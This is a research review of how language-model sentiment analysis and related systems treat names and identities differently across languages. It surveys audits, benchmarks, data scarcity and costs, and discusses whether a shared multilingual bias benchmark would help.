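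To separate politics from other traits, researchers replaced each politician's name with an invented one, keeping the gender, birth year and country. Most of the political differences disappeared. Women's names still scored 0.03 above the average and men's 0.01 below, while Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower. If adjacent labels are 1 point apart, the gender gap of 0.04 is equivalent to one sentence in 25 moving up one label. These figures combine six languages, so they cannot show whether the gap is larger in Arabic, for example, where more words change with gender.

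### The audit of January 2026

The 2026 audit by Elbouanani and colleagues includes sentiment as one of four tasks for each of three kinds of name: politicians, countries and companies. It covers 16 open models in English, Russian and Chinese, and has about 1.9 billion data points. For each sentence, it subtracts the average score over all names from each name's score and divides by the standard deviation, so a result of 0.1 means a name scored a tenth of a standard deviation above average.

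Women politicians averaged 0.075 and men −0.019. Political leaning could explain some of this gap, since the models favoured the left and women are more common there. It would account for only about 0.01 of the 0.094 gap, based on the numbers of men and women in each political group and the average scores for left and right. The averages for women and men also combine sentiment with three other tasks, including judgements of leadership, where women's advantage was largest, so the gap for sentiment alone could be much smaller.

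Country bias found on other tasks may also not carry over to sentiment analysis. Wealthy Western countries scored well above the Global South overall, but on sentiment most countries scored close to neutral, apart from a few such as Russia and Myanmar. The other tasks involved judgements, such as whether a country was credible, that may depend more on its reputation.

Overall, the bias was more than twice as large in English (0.203) as in Chinese (0.085) or Russian (0.088), but it ran in the same direction. Russian names averaged −0.031 in Russian and 0.001 in English, and Chinese names also scored lower in Chinese than in English. In the fine-tuned models of Levy and colleagues, by contrast, people from a country often scored higher in that country's language. The two studies differ in many ways, including whether the sentences were about ordinary people or about states, companies and politicians.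 Elbouanani and colleagues suspect that the models apply associations from English text to every language.

They also found that larger models were more biased than smaller ones, and that models trained to follow instructions were less biased than versions without that training. Both findings affect how well small or old models can stand in for newer ones. They also compared their generated sentences with real news. For politicians, the biases in the two sets had correlations of 0.70 to 0.98, so artificial wording probably did not cause the biases.

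### Asian and Western names in nine languages

In *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier test of Arabic tweets to Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. They again filled gaps in real, labelled posts, this time with Asian or Western items, and had four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Aya and Gemma) predict the sentiment. The families differed in which culture they linked to which sentiment, so a company that switched between them could also change the bias in its sentiment analysis.

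Hindi, Urdu and Korean have at least one sentiment test that swaps items from a local culture with Western ones. This comparison leaves out local minorities, such as Muslims in India. First names are only one of the test's six types of item. The others are authors, food, drinks, places and sports clubs.

### Police dispatch in English and Mandarin

The best comparison of gender and race gaps between languages tests police dispatch rather than sentiment. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models read transcripts of emergency calls and assign each a priority from 1 (no police response) to 5 (the most urgent). There were 15 scenarios, five each for religion, gender and race. The two versions of a call differed in only one cue, such as whether the person followed home at night was a woman or a man. The researchers ran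 each version 30 times per model and language.

For each model and scenario, Guey and colleagues took the difference between the average priorities of the two versions. They then averaged the sizes of these differences, ignoring their direction:

| Cue | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.133 | 0.128 |

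The gender gap was about twice as large for Mandarin callers as for English callers, while the race gap was about twice as large in English. An audit in only one language would therefore have underestimated one of the gaps in the other. An auditor who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the two languages are equally affected.

Three of the five gender scenarios produced a clear gap in Mandarin, and in all three the call about a female victim got higher priority. The largest relative change was in the scenario about underwear stolen from a laundry room, where the gap was significant in Mandarin (0.167) and absent in English. A different set of five scenarios might give a different ratio. The translator also adapted places and institutions to China, so the comparison covers more than grammar and vocabulary.

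When a caller described a man following them as Black, the models lowered the priority by 0.220 on average in English. When the caller described a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar as Black, they raised it by 0.116. These effects would partly cancel out in a mean score gap, so for race it matters to measure the size of the effects regardless of direction. Guey and colleagues suggest that training to avoid racist answers may have dampened reactions to race more than to religious dress.

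Nearly all the bias was in ambiguous calls. It averaged 0.015 for violence in progress, where the right answer was obvious, and 0.207 for calls such as loitering. Sentiment systems also tend to show larger gaps on neutral sentences, so an audit that uses only words like "furious" and "ecstatic" would probably underestimate the bias on lukewarm reviews.

### Local Reddit posts in four languages

*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) uses 12,000 Reddit posts originally written in English, Spanish, French and German instead of translated sentences. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, each chose ten times between a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical completion for each post. The score is 2 × |X − 5| / 10, where X is the number of times the model chose the stereotype. An even split scores 0, and ten identical choices score 1 whether or not they match the stereotype.

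| Language | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| Spanish | 0.310 | 0.305 | 0.330 |
| French | 0.250 | 0.285 | 0.317 |
| German | 0.285 | 0.323 | 0.350 |

Spanish has the highest score for gender, and German the highest for race and religion. But as Sun points out, a model choosing at random would average 0.246, so the English scores are what chance alone would produce. Most of the commercial models' averages were even lower. A low score is not evidence of fairness, because a model that favoured whichever option came first could also get one, since changing the order would produce an even split.

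The posts also differ between languages in topic and tone. Australian posts scored 0.059 higher than Canadian ones, a larger gap than the 0.034 between English and French overall. Sun's results therefore support testing each community separately, but they do not show that models are more prejudiced in German than in English.

### Salary advice in Hinglish

Many Indians write online in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, in both English and Hinglish, for salary estimates, pay rises, counter-offers and freelance prices. They changed one detail about the user or customer at a time, such as caste, religion, gender or home region, and measured the gap between two answers as a percentage of their average. For example, estimates of 1,000,000 and 1,200,000 rupees differ by 200,000 / 1,100,000, or 18%. The average gap was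 20.2%.

The gap was smaller in Hinglish than in English for five models, larger for three and about the same for GPT-5.4. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap fell from 14.3% to 9.3%, while DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 26.7% to 38.7%. The ranking of groups could also change, more for religion than for urban and rural users. An audit in English could therefore misidentify which religious group is worst off among Hinglish users.

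Not all of the 20.2% is systematic prejudice. Nair and colleagues measured how consistently each model ranked the groups across prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest average was 0.344. The models with the largest gaps, Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V3.2, were the least consistent, so much of their bias may be an erratic reaction to any change in the prompt.

### Stereotypes in other languages

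Several smaller studies also found that English results do not carry over:

- *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports stronger gender stereotypes about jobs, academic subjects, colours and sports in Persian than in English, for all four models tested.
- *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) compares how emotional models consider women and men with survey data from people in the corresponding country. When users prompted mainly English-trained models in Korean, Japanese or Chinese, the gap was often two to five times the human one.
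- *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) measures bias in texts that models wrote in South Asian languages. Hindu identities had higher bias scores than Muslim ones, the reverse of earlier studies in English.
- *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tests word associations in Dutch. All the models linked words from Straattaal, an urban youth variety, with names common among people of migrant background.

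The result on emotionality is the most relevant to sentiment analysis. A model that associates women with being more emotional might score a Korean woman's complaint as more intense than the same complaint from a man, but the study did not test how models score texts. The Dutch result also makes it plausible that models misread posts in Straattaal, as some English systems misread African American Vernacular English.

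### What carries over to sentiment analysis

The sentiment tests show directly that prompted models can label the same sentence differently depending on whose name is in it, in English and in several other languages. The size of a gender or race gap in sentiment scores probably also depends on the language, because in other tasks the same models gave different gaps when only the language and local details changed. These tasks cannot be used to predict which language would have the larger gap. In the dispatch study, the results for gender and race went in opposite directions, and in the January 2026 audit, the pattern for sentiment differed from that for other judgements about the same countries.

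No published study appears to have measured prompted models' mean score gap on the German, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese or Arabic versions of the English corpus, or on the Bengali sentence pairs. It is also unknown whether, in languages other than English, prompted models classify sentiment less accurately in men's writing than in women's, or whether the newest models are less biased than the 2024 and 2025 models that most of these audits used.

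Filling the first of these gaps would take relatively little computation. Running the German corpus's 8,436 sentences ten times with each of four prompts would take about 337,000 short requests per model, just over 1% of the number in the 2025 study of politicians.

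## What is under-studied, and why are resources scarce?

Outside English, researchers have tested sentiment scores for gender bias in at least eight languages, five of which are among the best-resourced in the world. Researchers who speak a language, know which groups its speakers look down on, and expect to get an audit published are harder to find than money or data. A lack of money and data, which people usually blame for the gaps, does play a part, but a basic test set takes about a week to build, and dozens of languages with labelled texts still have no bias test.

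### Which languages have a test?

The table lists what sentiment tests cover in each language.

| Language | Gender | Race, ethnicity or migrant origin | Religion or nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | African American, Latino and Arab names; racial labels | Both |
| Spanish | Yes | Migrant and Latino names; American racial labels | Both |
| Arabic | Yes | Arab and Anglo names | Nationality |
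| German | Yes | Immigrant groups | Nationality |
| Japanese | Yes | Ethnic and national minorities | None |
| Chinese | Yes | American racial labels only | Both |
| Italian | Yes | American racial labels only | Both |
| Hebrew | Yes | American racial labels only | Both |
| Bengali | Yes | None | Both |
| Dutch, French, Turkish | None | Only through nationality words | Nationality |

It leaves out audits that used politicians' names and those that pooled people's names with food and places.

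In *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*, Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023) tested for nationality bias in Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German and Turkish. They trained a small classifier on top of a frozen pre-trained model, using over 3,500 generated sentences per language that mention no nationality, such as "This day is making me feel angry". They avoided existing sentiment data because a bad review of a Mexican restaurant can teach a system that "Mexican" is a negative word. To measure bias, they scored neutral sentences that name a nationality and subtracted the score of the same sentence with the nationality blanked out.

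In one such sentence, the Turkish model's score rose by 0.16 for a Turk and fell by 0.17 for a Greek, while the Dutch model's fell by 0.40 for a Turk and rose by 0.40 for a Greek. Köksal and colleagues also compared the English model's scores with its pre-training text. Nationalities that appeared in more positive sentences tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.59 across 30 groups. This is good evidence that pre-training text is one source of the bias, but the method does not measure finished systems.

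Kiritchenko and Mohammad had Spanish and Arabic systems from the 2018 contest to test for bias, but their test sentences were only in English. Câmara and colleagues pointed out this gap in 2022 and used the contest's tweets to fill it.

### Counting bias tests of every kind

Sentiment analysis is a small part of research on bias in language models. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviews 106 papers on bias outside English published through 2024. The review counts a benchmark once for each language it covers, for a total of 376 tests in 67 languages.

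| Tests per language | Languages |
|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | Chinese (30), Spanish (28), French and German (24 each), Arabic (20) |
| 10 to 19 | Hindi and Italian (16 each), Russian (14), Korean (12), Japanese and Portuguese (11 each) |
| 5 to 9 | 14 languages, including Indonesian (9), Bengali and Turkish (8 each) and Danish (6) |
| 2 to 4 | 21 languages, including Thai and Urdu (4 each) and Swahili (2) |
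| 1 | 21 languages, including Ganda, Wolof and Welsh |

Five languages have a third of the tests. Swahili, Ganda and Wolof, the only sub-Saharan African languages on the list, have four tests in total, while Danish has six. Of the world's 35 most widely spoken languages, 19 have fewer than ten tests, and five of those, including Hausa and Javanese, have none.

The counts are approximate because Gamboa and colleagues searched titles and abstracts in English-language databases, so they probably missed some work published in Chinese or Japanese. The counts also don't measure the quality of the tests. In 61 of the 106 papers, the researchers adapted some or all of their material from an existing test, usually an American one, and such material may not fit the new culture. For example, an American test links drug use with poverty, but Korean researchers found that Koreans associate drug use with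 the upper classes. Only 45 of the 124 benchmarks came with an explicit account of how their makers dealt with such differences.

Few of these tests evaluate finished software. Most measure associations in word embeddings, the probabilities a model gives to stereotyped sentences, or the text it generates. Only eight of the 106 papers measured how well a system performs a classification task for different groups. Hindi, for example, has 16 tests but may have none that a company could use to check whether its review-analysis software is biased.

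Newer studies have begun to cover social bias in African contexts, but they don't test sentiment scores. *AfriStereo* (2025) collects stereotypes from African contexts because most benchmarks reflect Western social hierarchies. *SAFARI* (2026) does similar work with communities in sub-Saharan Africa. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares English and Swahili by asking two commercial models to finish sentences about groups defined by nine traits, such as ethnicity, disability and migration status. An auditor could use this material to choose groups and words, but would still need to write sentence pairs that should receive equal sentiment scores.

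### Groups and questions without a test

Most of the research is about gender. Of the 106 papers, 92 study sexism, and most treat gender as male or female. Only 18 include non-binary people, and only eight include transgender people.

None of the non-English tests in the first table covers non-binary people. Levy and colleagues adapted English templates from researchers who had included them, but kept only men and women. Grammatical gender makes such a test harder to write in some languages. Some non-binary Spanish speakers, for example, use the newer form *cansade* instead of *cansado* or *cansada* ("tired"). This form is probably missing from the training data of a system fine-tuned on product reviews, so a low score could reflect either bias against the person or the unfamiliar word.

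The existing test for racial bias in Chinese sentiment analysis fits China poorly because Levy and colleagues translated American categories (White, Black, African American, Hispanic and Asian). One of their systems labelled the English sentence "As a Black woman, she feels hopeless" positive and its Chinese translation negative. For the same sentence about an Asian woman, it labelled the English negative and the Chinese positive. All four sentences should be negative, so the example reveals an error tied to identity. But the test's Chinese word for "Asian", 亚裔 (*yayi*), means "of Asian descent", and people in China mostly use it for people living abroad. The test also cannot measure how a system treats Uyghurs or Tibetans.

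Other forms of prejudice are missing from sentiment tests in languages besides English because no English test covered them. The clearest case is caste, which no sentiment test in an Indian language seems to include. Indian researchers have added it to tests of language models, and Levy and colleagues suggest it for future work on sentiment. Many Indian surnames signal caste, so a test could swap them the way the English test swaps first names. Chinese researchers have written bias tests about household registration, which ties a citizen's access to services to a home district, and Korean researchers have covered pregnancy, marital status and family structure.

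Few studies test combined identities. Câmara and colleagues and Levy and colleagues tested some, but the German, Japanese and Bengali audits treat each identity separately, so they could miss a bias that specifically affects, for example, Hindu women.

Most tests also cover only one variety of a language. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used translators from Spain, Germany, Japan and mainland China, and they warn that their results may not hold for Latin American Spanish or for Chinese in traditional characters. Levy and colleagues used one translator per language and did not specify where the translator should come from. Since most Spanish speakers live in Latin America, the results for Spanish may apply to only a minority of its speakers.

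We know even less about bias against the people who write the texts. Outside English, the Swahili study by Oketch and colleagues comes closest to testing for it. Public datasets are little help for further studies because their makers deliberately remove details that identify the writers.

Nobody seems to have measured what biased sentiment scores do to people outside English-speaking countries. Gamboa and colleagues found that all the studies they reviewed examined how systems portray groups, and none examined how systems distribute resources. They suggest that most languages have few systems that allocate anything, because labelled data is scarce. This is plausible for Wolof but not for Spanish or Japanese, in which companies already use sentiment analysis.

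### Is labelled data the bottleneck?

A low-resource language has little text, labelled data or software for language technology, even if many people speak it. A 2020 study by Joshi and colleagues sorted the world's languages into six classes by the resources available. Das and colleagues report that it classified 0.28% of languages as "winners" and 88.38% as "left behind". The winners are English, Chinese, Spanish, French, German, Arabic and Japanese. The two teams rebuilt the Equity Evaluation Corpus only in languages from this group.

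These percentages give a language with a thousand speakers the same weight as one with 100 million, and they predate today's large language models. In newer results from *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0 classified texts by topic in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English. But every model tested did better on average in English than in African languages, and translation into African languages was especially difficult.

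Recognising emotions is also harder than recognising topics. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) tested five prompted models on new datasets in 28 languages. The table shows the best F1 score (0 to 100) any model reached in each language.

| Language | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 80 |
| Spanish (Latin American) | 73 |
| English | 66 |
| Hausa | 52 |
| Swahili | 33 |
| Yoruba | 27 |
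| Emakhuwa (Mozambique) | 20 |

The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones probably score higher. Scores are also not strictly comparable across languages. For example, most of the Hindi sentences express just one emotion, and people wrote them for the dataset. Still, a gap between 66 and 20 is too large for differences in the texts alone to explain. The gap matters for audits because it is hard to learn much about bias from a system that misreads most texts.

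But labelled data is growing quickly. BRIGHTER has nearly 100,000 texts labelled for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. *AfriSenti* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) has more than 110,000 tweets in 14 African languages, which were used in the 2023 contest mentioned earlier. Neither project tested for bias between groups of people. Together, the two collections cover 33 languages and regional varieties, counting Algerian and Moroccan Arabic separately from the standard Arabic of the test sentences. Of these, 29 have none of the tests in the first table. Bengali already had 19 sentiment datasets when Das and colleagues ran their second audit, but only one set of sentences for testing bias.

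Collecting this data required workarounds. The *AfriSenti* team could not filter tweets by language to find Igbo, because Twitter's language detection supported only one African language, Amharic. They searched by location instead, but a search for Lagos returned a mixture of Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Pidgin and English, so they narrowed the results with lists of common words and emotion words. For Twi and Xitsonga, native speakers sorted 2,000 tweets by hand, and the team used these to train a language detector. Twitter changed its access policy in 2023, after the team had finished, so other researchers may not be able to repeat the method. For Algerian Arabic, the BRIGHTER team had a novel translated from French and labelled sentences from the translation.

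Existing datasets can also become unavailable. The 2023 audits by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues rely on the Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus, whose six languages are all among Joshi's winners. Amazon now lists the corpus as "deprecated" and no longer hosts it. After FynoM reported a failed download in *DatasetGenerationError*, a thread on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, the site's staff contacted the corpus team, who replied that Amazon had decided to stop distributing it. A copy remains in MTEB, a collection of tests for language models, as *AmazonReviewsClassification*. Anyone can still run the 2023 test sentences on the models Goldfarb-Tarrant's team released, but retraining those models now depends on copies like this one.

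A lack of labelled data therefore explains part of the gap. Without labelled data, a developer cannot fine-tune a system in the language or check how accurate a borrowed one is. But an auditor can run counterfactual pairs through a prompted model without labelled data, and labelled data already exists for the 29 languages and varieties above.

### Does it cost too much?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues spent about a week working with native speakers to develop a process for translating their test sentences. The translation then took about four hours per language.

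Suppose that in that week one translator and one researcher each worked 40 hours. If every language needed its own week, the total would be 84 hours per language, or $4,200 at $50 an hour. If one week covered all four languages, the total would be 24 hours per language, or $1,200. These estimates leave out the time to find sources on minorities, write the program that fills in the templates and review the results. Using several wordings of each template and having a second native speaker check them might triple the higher figure, to about $13,000. That is a lot of money for a student, but not for a company that sells sentiment software in that language.

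Labelling training data can take far longer than labelling a test set. The *AfriSenti* tweets needed roughly three judgements each, or 330,000 in all. At ten seconds per judgement, that is about 920 hours, or 65 per language, which is similar to the time needed for a test set. But labelling 200,000 reviews per language the same way, as many as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used, would take about 1,670 hours, close to a year's work for one person. Amazon's corpus didn't need this labelling because reviewers had already given each product a star rating.

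An audit also needs only modest computing. Das and colleagues fine-tuned 38 Bengali systems for one study, and testing a prompted model takes few requests. Finding the source of bias takes more computing because it may involve pre-training models from scratch, as Levy and colleagues did with Wikipedia text.

Machine translation can reduce the cost of test sentences further, at least in European languages. Rowe and colleagues used Google Translate for the templates of their stereotype test in 30 languages. Expert translators scored the translations 98.8 out of 100 on average, and the team had to amend templates in only three languages. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) describes using language models to translate bias templates and write new versions of them. This worked slightly better when the models paraphrased before translating.

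Translating an existing test with a model is least likely to work where tests are scarcest, since models are weakest at translating into low-resource languages. It also carries over the prejudices of the original test. A 2026 study, *Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali*, describes four shortcuts for collecting biased Bengali sentences: searching with word lists, using classifiers, comparing translations and having GPT write examples. English-based methods transferred poorly, so the researchers carried out two field studies in rural and low-income areas. Fieldwork takes much longer than my four-hour estimate above, which covers only translating a test, not building one around local prejudices.

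Cost is therefore a poor explanation for why Portuguese and Hindi lack a basic gender test, but a better one for why no test reflects what Hausa speakers consider insulting.

### Who can write the sentences?

Researchers tend to test the languages they speak. Levy and colleagues included only languages that at least one of them spoke natively, and Köksal and colleagues also chose theirs based on what their team could speak. This is sensible, because a researcher who cannot read the sentences cannot catch mistakes like those in the printed Spanish and Arabic word lists, but it makes coverage depend on who works in the labs that study bias. Gamboa and colleagues found that researchers themselves had written or adapted much of the material in 59 of 124 benchmarks.

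Native speakers are harder to hire as annotators for some languages than for others. For BRIGHTER, 122 people labelled English texts through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Such platforms have few speakers of low-resource languages, so the BRIGHTER team recruited most other annotators directly. Hausa had five annotators, and Igbo, Yoruba and Emakhuwa had three each. One annotator's opinions, including any prejudice about an ethnic group, have much more influence in a group of three than in a group of 122.

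To build a bias test, even a fluent speaker needs evidence about which names and words signal a group. This evidence usually comes from governments or social scientists, who have not always collected it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left race out of their Chinese test because they lacked such evidence. The French census does not record race or ethnicity, which makes it hard to determine which names are common among minorities, so a name test for French would first need a survey.

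Grammar is another reason resources are scarce. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), about translation from and into Basque, notes that most tests of gender bias depend on English pronouns and agreement. Languages without grammatical gender, like Basque, mostly lack their own tests, and translating the English pronoun pairs into them fails, as it does in Turkish.

*Building Better* (2024) surveyed researchers who build resources for under-served languages, and they reported similar problems. More than 60% said they work on low-resource languages because existing resources are so limited. Respondents complained that datasets often rely on translation, ignore regional varieties and follow the standard version of a language, which well-funded institutions tend to favour. Existing resources are often not freely available. Many of the languages are also mainly spoken, so there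 is little text to collect.

### Can outsiders test commercial software?

Most companies do not publish the sentiment models they sell, but an auditor can still run counterfactual pairs on any service that accepts text and returns scores. The two Bengali audits left out commercial services, and testing those would mainly require money for the requests.

Closed software is a bigger obstacle to studying the effects of biased scores. Outsiders usually don't know which products use sentiment scores, what score triggers an action or whether a person checks it. Some software is unavailable to the public, such as U.S. Customs and Border Protection's monitoring tool. A researcher might show that a German system gives sentences about Turks lower scores but be unable to find out whether any Turkish customer waited longer for help.

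The 2018 contest solved the problem of access by requiring entrants to let the organisers analyse their systems' output in any way they liked. The 2023 contest on African languages drew more than 200 participants. If its organisers had had test sentences for bias, they could have asked teams to run their systems on those too, which would have produced the first large audit in any of the 14 languages.

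### What do conferences and funders reward?

It is hard to measure how far academic incentives discourage audits. Of the 106 papers that Gamboa and colleagues reviewed, 97 came from the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language technology. The three other conference series they searched, two on ethics and fairness and one on machine learning, contributed only two papers. Gamboa and colleagues call this suggestive but not conclusive. They didn't search other large machine-learning conferences or any on human-computer interaction, the field of the Bengali audits. The low count could also arise because researchers rarely submit such work elsewhere, rather than because reviewers reject it.

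Funding for sentiment data has come from many small sources. BRIGHTER acknowledges support from Google DeepMind, a German state ministry, the Volkswagen Foundation, a university faculty in Indonesia and Sweden's national language bank, among others. One of its lead researchers also had support from the Lacuna Fund, which was set up by the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and a Canadian development agency. This money paid for labelled texts, which many people can reuse to build systems. Fewer funders would plausibly pay for a bias test, because it is useful mainly to auditors and a company may not welcome the result. However, no study seems to have compared funding for bias tests with funding for labelled texts.

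Large companies have influenced which audits exist. Amazon interns led both *Bias Beyond English*, by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, and the five-language study by Levy and colleagues. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues chose languages that had public training data, and that data was a corpus of Amazon reviews.

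## Would a multilingual bias benchmark help?

A benchmark is a public set of test items with a fixed scoring method for comparing systems. The Equity Evaluation Corpus is one for English. A benchmark for sentiment analysis in many languages would probably help developers choose the least biased system for a given language, if speakers of that language pick the groups and write the sentences. It would be much less useful for showing which languages have the most biased software.

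The case for building one has four premises:

- Bias differs between languages.
- English results do not predict it.
- Ordinary engineering choices change it.
- Without a shared test, nobody can compare systems or notice the bias.

### Which premises hold up

The evidence on engineering choices is the most direct because the tests by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and the Bengali audits described earlier examined sentiment systems. Developers usually make such choices to save money or raise accuracy, and accuracy scores do not measure the effect on bias.

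There is also good evidence that English results do not carry over to other languages, but most of it comes from stereotype tests. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) gave ten open language models 362 English items, each with one ending that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it, and measured which ending each model gave the higher probability. Kumar then machine-translated the items into seven languages and, for comparison, reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back.

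Items' original scores correlated at 0.48 with their scores after rewording, but at only 0.23 with their scores after translation. The Hindi scores were not just noise, since they correlated at 0.84 with the scores Kumar got after rewording some of the translations in Hindi. Bad translations were not the main cause of the drop either, since the correlation was still only 0.27 for translations that fully kept the contrast between the two endings.

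It is less clear whether the amount of bias differs between languages. The best-controlled evidence comes from a translation of part of the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), an American set of multiple-choice questions about two people. One item might describe an old man and a young man setting up a printer and ask who struggled. If the text does not say, the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. *MBBQ* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) translated these questions into Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, and added a control version that replaces the stereotyped groups with ordinary first names to separate bias from poor reading. Bias differed significantly between languages in all but the most accurate of the seven models tested, and was usually highest in Spanish and lowest in English or Turkish.

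Kumar found the opposite pattern. All ten models had a lower average stereotype score in every other language than in English, though the drop in Spanish was no larger than the drop from rewording alone. *BharatBBQ* (2025), a version of BBQ for India, instead found significantly more bias in Indian languages than in English. One possible explanation is that Kumar's items mostly contain American stereotypes, while *BharatBBQ* covers Indian ones, including caste. Models may have learned each set mainly from text in the languages of the people who hold those stereotypes. The pattern of bias clearly differs between languages, but there is no reliable ranking of languages by amount of bias.

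The last premise is only partly right. Comparing systems requires a shared test, but a test in one language is enough to notice bias, as the Bengali audits showed. Where no test exists, developers rarely check. *You Reap What You Sow* (Talat, Névéol and colleagues, 2022), a position paper on testing multilingual models for bias, listed 24 of the largest language models of the time. Seven had a published bias evaluation, and all seven were English-only. Having a test does not guarantee that anyone will fix the bias, though. Gamboa and colleagues found that research on bias outside English mostly stops at measuring it.

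These premises support having a test in every language more strongly than they support having the same test in every language.

### What already exists

Several multilingual bias benchmarks exist, but the largest do not test sentiment analysis. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* covers the most languages of those described here. A team at Meta combined 118 descriptions of people, such as "deaf" or "Sikh", with three templates to make 325 English sentences. Professional linguists translated these into 50 languages, with separate masculine and feminine versions where the grammar requires them, and reviewers from other companies checked the results. The 20,459 sentences test machine translation and how models represent sentences internally.

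The Meta team translated whole sentences because not every language lets words fit into a template as English does. A later version, *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024), translates sentence patterns, nouns and descriptions separately, then uses a program to combine them into far more sentences. This is close to how researchers rebuilt the Equity Evaluation Corpus, but the new set also tests machine translation.

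For *SHADES*, Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 native and fluent speakers of 16 languages, with at least two people per language, and asked them to write down stereotypes that people hold where they have lived. The researchers translated all 304 stereotypes into English and from there into the other languages. Each speaker then marked which ones people in their own region would recognise. For example, a Hindi speaker contributed the idea that children are pure at heart, which was marked as familiar in more than 30 regions.

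*SHADES* tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotype than to a contrasting sentence, such as "Boys like blue" against "Girls like blue", and whether a chatbot agrees with the stereotype. An auditor could reuse these pairs, because a sentiment system should give both sentences the same score. But the sentences are generalisations about whole groups, and sentiment software mostly processes reviews and posts about particular people and things.

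Fort, Alonso Alemany and colleagues (2024) extended a French version of an American stereotype test to seven more languages, adding 11,139 sentence pairs. Models in every language preferred the stereotyped sentence for most types of bias. Other teams have adapted BBQ. *GG-BBQ* (2025), a German test of gender bias, lists versions in Dutch, Turkish, Spanish, Basque, Chinese, Korean and Japanese, and *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) adds one in Catalan and another in Spanish.

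| Benchmark | Languages | How its makers built it | What it measures | Sentiment analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multilingual Holistic Bias* | 50 | Professional translation from English | Machine translation, sentence representations | No |
| *SHADES* (Mitchell and colleagues) | 16 | Speakers wrote and translated stereotypes | Preference for or agreement with stereotypes | No |
| Fort and colleagues | 7 added to French | Translation and adaptation | Preference for stereotyped sentences | No |
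| *MBBQ* (Neplenbroek and colleagues) | 4 | Machine translation checked by native speakers | Stereotyped answers to questions | No |
| *BharatBBQ* | 8 | Indian questions, translated and verified | Stereotyped answers to questions | No |
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | 5 | English templates rebuilt with local groups | Star ratings | Yes |
| Câmara and colleagues | 3 | English templates translated, new lists of names | Emotion scores | Yes |
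| Levy and colleagues | 5 | Human translation from English | Probability that a sentence is positive | Yes |

The stereotype tests cannot replace a sentiment test, because a pre-trained model's bias is a poor predictor of its bias after fine-tuning. The three sentiment tests use different output scales and groups, so their results cannot be combined.

### Translated tests carry American categories

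Talat and colleagues warn that a translated benchmark may find only biases common in English-speaking countries. They point out that "parental leave is for mothers" is a stereotype in the United States but not in Sweden, where parents share the leave.

*MBBQ* shows how much a benchmark can lose when it includes only stereotypes that people hold in all of its languages. Neplenbroek and colleagues, who worked with four languages, dropped race, religion and nationality because these differ too much between cultures, and asked native speakers which of the remaining stereotypes they recognised. Turkish speakers recognised only six of the 25 templates about sexual orientation. Of BBQ's 325 templates, 98 remained. The benchmark allows a fair comparison of the four languages, but it omits the identities for which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found the most consistent gaps in sentiment scores.

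Machine translation adds errors of its own. In Kumar's items, the name "Ebony" became the word for the wood. It is also one of the African American names in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, so a machine-translated copy of the corpus could contain the same error. In 37 other cases the stereotyped and contrasting endings became identical, mostly because the target language does not mark gender on the pronoun. *Global Voices, Local Biases* also reports that human translations suit bias tests better than machine translations.

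A benchmark can avoid much of this by treating the English test as a starting point. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test for Bangladesh, describes how the Korean version of the American test BBQ did so. It kept each template, changed the group it targets, or removed it, then added templates specific to Korea and confirmed the targets with a survey. A machine translation of BBQ measured bias differently. Local adaptation also matters within one language. *BharatBBQ* includes Bengali, but its questions are about Indian society, so *BanglaBBQ* has separate ones for Bangladesh.

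### Gaps in different languages may not be comparable

Once teams adapt a test locally, a gap of 0.10 in Korean and a gap of 0.05 in Bengali no longer measure the same thing. Two versions of a test are comparable only if both measure the same thing, a property called measurement invariance in psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits. Fort and colleagues similarly reported from practice that comparability between languages and contexts was a major difficulty.

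Exact translation does not guarantee comparable scores either. Seshadri and colleagues showed that wording changes results even within English, and models split text in different languages into pieces of different sizes. Kumar therefore recommends reporting a "noise floor", the gap that appears when only the wording changes. Kumar's floor was about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hindi averaged 0.030 lower than English, a gap much larger than this floor, while Spanish averaged only 0.007 lower.

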